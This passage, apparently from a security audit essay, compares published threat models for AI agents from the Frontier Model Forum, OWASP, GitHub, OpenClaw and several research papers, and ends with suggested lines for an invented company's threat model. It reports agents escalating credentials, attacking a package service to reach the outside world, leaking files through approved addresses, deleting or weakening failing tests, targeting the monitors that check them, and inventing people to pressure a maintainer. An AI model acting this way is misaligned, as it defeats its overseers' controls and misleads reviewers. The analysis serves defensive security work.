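The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, third parties that the agent deals with, and users. It lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools as the main routes of attack. It distinguishes *probabilistic* controls, such as a classifier that usually spots an injection, from *deterministic* ones, such as a sandbox or a network rule. It recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that manipulating the agent's context cannot override them.

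Using deterministic controls is good advice against prompt injection, but a deterministic control can still have a bug. A firewall that applies the same rule every time gives no protection if the agent finds a flaw in it, which the agent can exploit without persuading anyone. The brief's open research questions include permissions that change with the task, monitoring that respects privacy, and better benchmarks, but not agents that break the isolation itself.

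The brief also recommends checking for the "lethal trifecta", Willison's name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Denying the agent any one of the three blocks the usual route for stealing data. The test works well for an email assistant but less well for an agent that can acquire what it lacks. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, so they appeared not to meet the third condition, but they gained the ability to communicate externally by attacking the package service. A team that uses the test should ask which of the three properties the agent could acquire, as well as which it has been given.

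Allowing email only to approved recipients, one of the suggested remedies, reduces the risk, as the Forum says. But it has a similar weakness, as Claude Cowork leaked files through an address that had to be on its list of approved addresses. The brief therefore has a blank for approved services.

OWASP is more specific and does better, covering five cells. It tells reviewers to treat build scripts, package settings and anything else that runs automatically as security-critical. It calls rule files a persistence mechanism and warns that the agent itself may modify them. It also describes *review anchoring*, in which a reviewer who has read the request concentrates on the part of the change that answers it and misses an edit to an unrelated file. Its remedy is to look at every changed file and automatically flag those outside the task.

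Some of this advice applies to a misaligned model as well as a prompt-injected one, although OWASP hardly discusses misalignment. OWASP says agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting the failing test, weakening the check or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. It therefore gives no credit for a passing test suite when the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

The cheat sheet is weakest on sandboxes. It recommends development containers, restricted shells, virtual machines and temporary cloud workspaces in a single line, as if they were interchangeable. A restricted shell is much easier to escape than a well-built virtual machine, and even virtual machines vary, as the contrast between Firecracker and ordinary virtual machines showed. A team that follows the advice will be safer than one that runs the agent with a developer's full rights, but it won't know how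 much safer.

### Two agent makers outside the table

GitHub and OpenClaw also publish threat models, but each spreads its material over several pages, so a topic missing from one page may be covered on another. Some of their statements are still worth testing.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the design of Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside GitHub's automation service. The post dates from 9 March, two months before the first note on OpenAI's message board. It assumes that an agent will try to "read and write state that it shouldn't" and to communicate through unintended channels. No one published a much better forecast of the board. GitHub also notes that its automation service puts everything in one shared trust domain, which is convenient for ordinary scripts but gives an untrusted agent a large blast radius.

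GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an adversary that can make a compromised component behave arbitrarily "within the privileges granted to them". OpenAI's agents exceeded their privileges by turning an ordinary credential into an administrator's. GitHub partly allows for this with layers, each meant to limit the damage when one above it fails.

Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recounts a real attack on this design, called GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026. An outsider posted a public issue that steered a workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. GitHub had prepared for unintended channels, but the comment was an intended one, and the problem came from combining it with too much read access. Aident adds that GitHub's documentation treats the agent's token scope as a security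 boundary, so the workflow's owner would have to narrow it.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* acknowledges that nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges, and it lists skill sandboxing among its most urgent recommendations. Its three attack chains end in stolen credentials, executed commands and leaked data. None ends in lasting control of the agent, although MITRE, whose categories the threat model uses, had demonstrated this against OpenClaw in February. The threat model does list persistence as a threat, but underemphasizes it.

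### Whether papers trust the enforcement layer too much

The earlier examples suggest that research papers may treat the model's intentions as untrustworthy but assume that it can't break the layer that enforces the rules. Readers can use the table to test this.

Wu and colleagues fit this pattern exactly, with an all-knowing adversary that can't touch the monitor. Their assumptions are hard to reconcile, because the adversary knows the verification logic completely, yet the trusted part is "completely opaque" to it. Perhaps they mean that the adversary knows the design but can't see the running program. Even then, an adversary that knows a checker's full logic is very well placed to look for bugs in it.

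The assumption also affects what the experiments can show. In one of the paper's tests, a model spent 12 rounds trying to get data out of a simulated company, then stopped and acknowledged that it couldn't succeed. The paper presents this as a benefit of using logic to block actions. By contrast, OpenAI found that when its agents were blocked, they rarely gave up on a task and turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. A model like that, faced with rules it can't satisfy, may well target the program that checks them.

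Fokou also fits, and compares the trusted engine to an operating system kernel. The comparison was reassuring in April, but less so a month later, when the ExploitGym results showed models exploiting known kernel flaws. Fokou trusts the engine's code and host, though, much more than its judgement, which the threat model allows the agent to attack.

The other two papers fit the hypothesis only in part. Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies that would let the agent tamper with the monitor, but they don't claim that tampering is impossible. The practical result is similar, because the guarantee doesn't cover a flaw that an ordinary permitted tool call can trigger. Still, users can at least see from the exclusion what to check. Bodea and colleagues trust their hardware and runtime, as the hypothesis predicts, but their distrust of the model is weaker. It largely ends once the model has passed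 the attestation check, although Omega still checks the agent's external actions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has no row in the table because it is a position paper with no single system to defend, but its call for a monitor that withstands the model makes it the clearest exception. However, its stated scope excludes model deception, including evaluation awareness, because it assigns misaligned models with no outside attacker to AI safety research. Yet it analyses the OpenAI incident, which had no outside attacker, addressing the failure of the enforcement layer but not the model's intentions.

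The hypothesis therefore holds clearly for two of the four papers, and its second half holds in some form for all four. The exception seems to differ from these papers in its timing. It was revised after the OpenAI incident, while all four first appeared before the incident. Researchers may have had no reason to doubt the enforcement layer until July, in which case papers written in 2027 should look different.

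The papers' threat models don't address a model's disbelief that its target is real, but their defences can still handle it. A monitor that checks each network address against a list of permitted targets will stop an attack on a real company even if the model believes the company is fictional. The omission matters more when a design relies on the model's judgement or when nobody has written the list.

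### How far to trust the result

Several marks could reasonably go the other way. The most generous are those given to Anthropic for isolation flaws, to Wu for disbelief and to OpenAI's August entry for pressure on reviewers. OpenAI mentions such pressure mainly to report that it found little evidence of it, though its monitors do look for deception. If all three marks became blanks, the total covered would fall from 30 to 27. The rows from before July would then cover only one of the 32 cells for later abilities, which would strengthen the main pattern. Two people repeating the audit should mark the cells separately and compare their marks before discussing any.

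The choice of columns also biases the table towards what writers missed. All eight abilities were included because they worked somewhere. If writers foresaw an attack and the resulting defence stopped it, there was no incident and so no column. The table can still show that writers missed some abilities, but not how often their predictions led to a successful defence.

Anthropic and OpenAI surely have internal threat models, and the published versions may be much thinner because the companies have good reasons not to publish every detail. The audit measures what a customer or an outside researcher can learn, which is less than what the engineers know. It doesn't measure how well anyone is protected. For example, Anthropic's coverage of approved services is excellent because its own proxy had failed, and many of OpenAI's August entries describe work in progress, such as tools to stop every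 evaluation of a given type at once.

An ability that appears once may also be rare. Anthropic's serious incidents came from a tiny fraction of its test runs, and only one model is known to have invented people to pressure a maintainer. A small team could sensibly decide not to defend against that last risk, but it should still record it as a non-goal, because that takes one line and the deployed model may change within months.

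Finally, the documents can change without notice. The Forum's brief and OWASP's cheat sheet are undated, and Palumbo and colleagues have revised their paper since February, so the original wording may have been different. Anyone who repeats the audit should save a copy of each text along with the marks.

### The same audit on the bug-fixing agent

The invented company can check its own threat model against the eight columns. The threat model already covers injection, isolation flaws and cooperation. After studying attacks on real products, the company added lines on planted files and lasting notes. The threat model lists leaks through approved services as an accepted risk, with an owner and a condition for reopening it.

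Disbelief is missing. The company's developers sometimes test the agent on invented bugs, so a model could come to treat a real repository as another exercise. Pressure on reviewers is half covered: developers know that the description of a change is the agent's own account, but nothing prepares them for a stranger who asks them to hurry up and merge it. The company needs two more lines:

- The agent may believe that it is in a test. No permission depends on what it believes, and nobody tells it that an environment is simulated or offline unless the harness enforces that.
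- Messages that urge a developer to approve a change may come from the agent or from accounts it controls. A developer confirms any such request with a colleague in person or by phone before acting on it.
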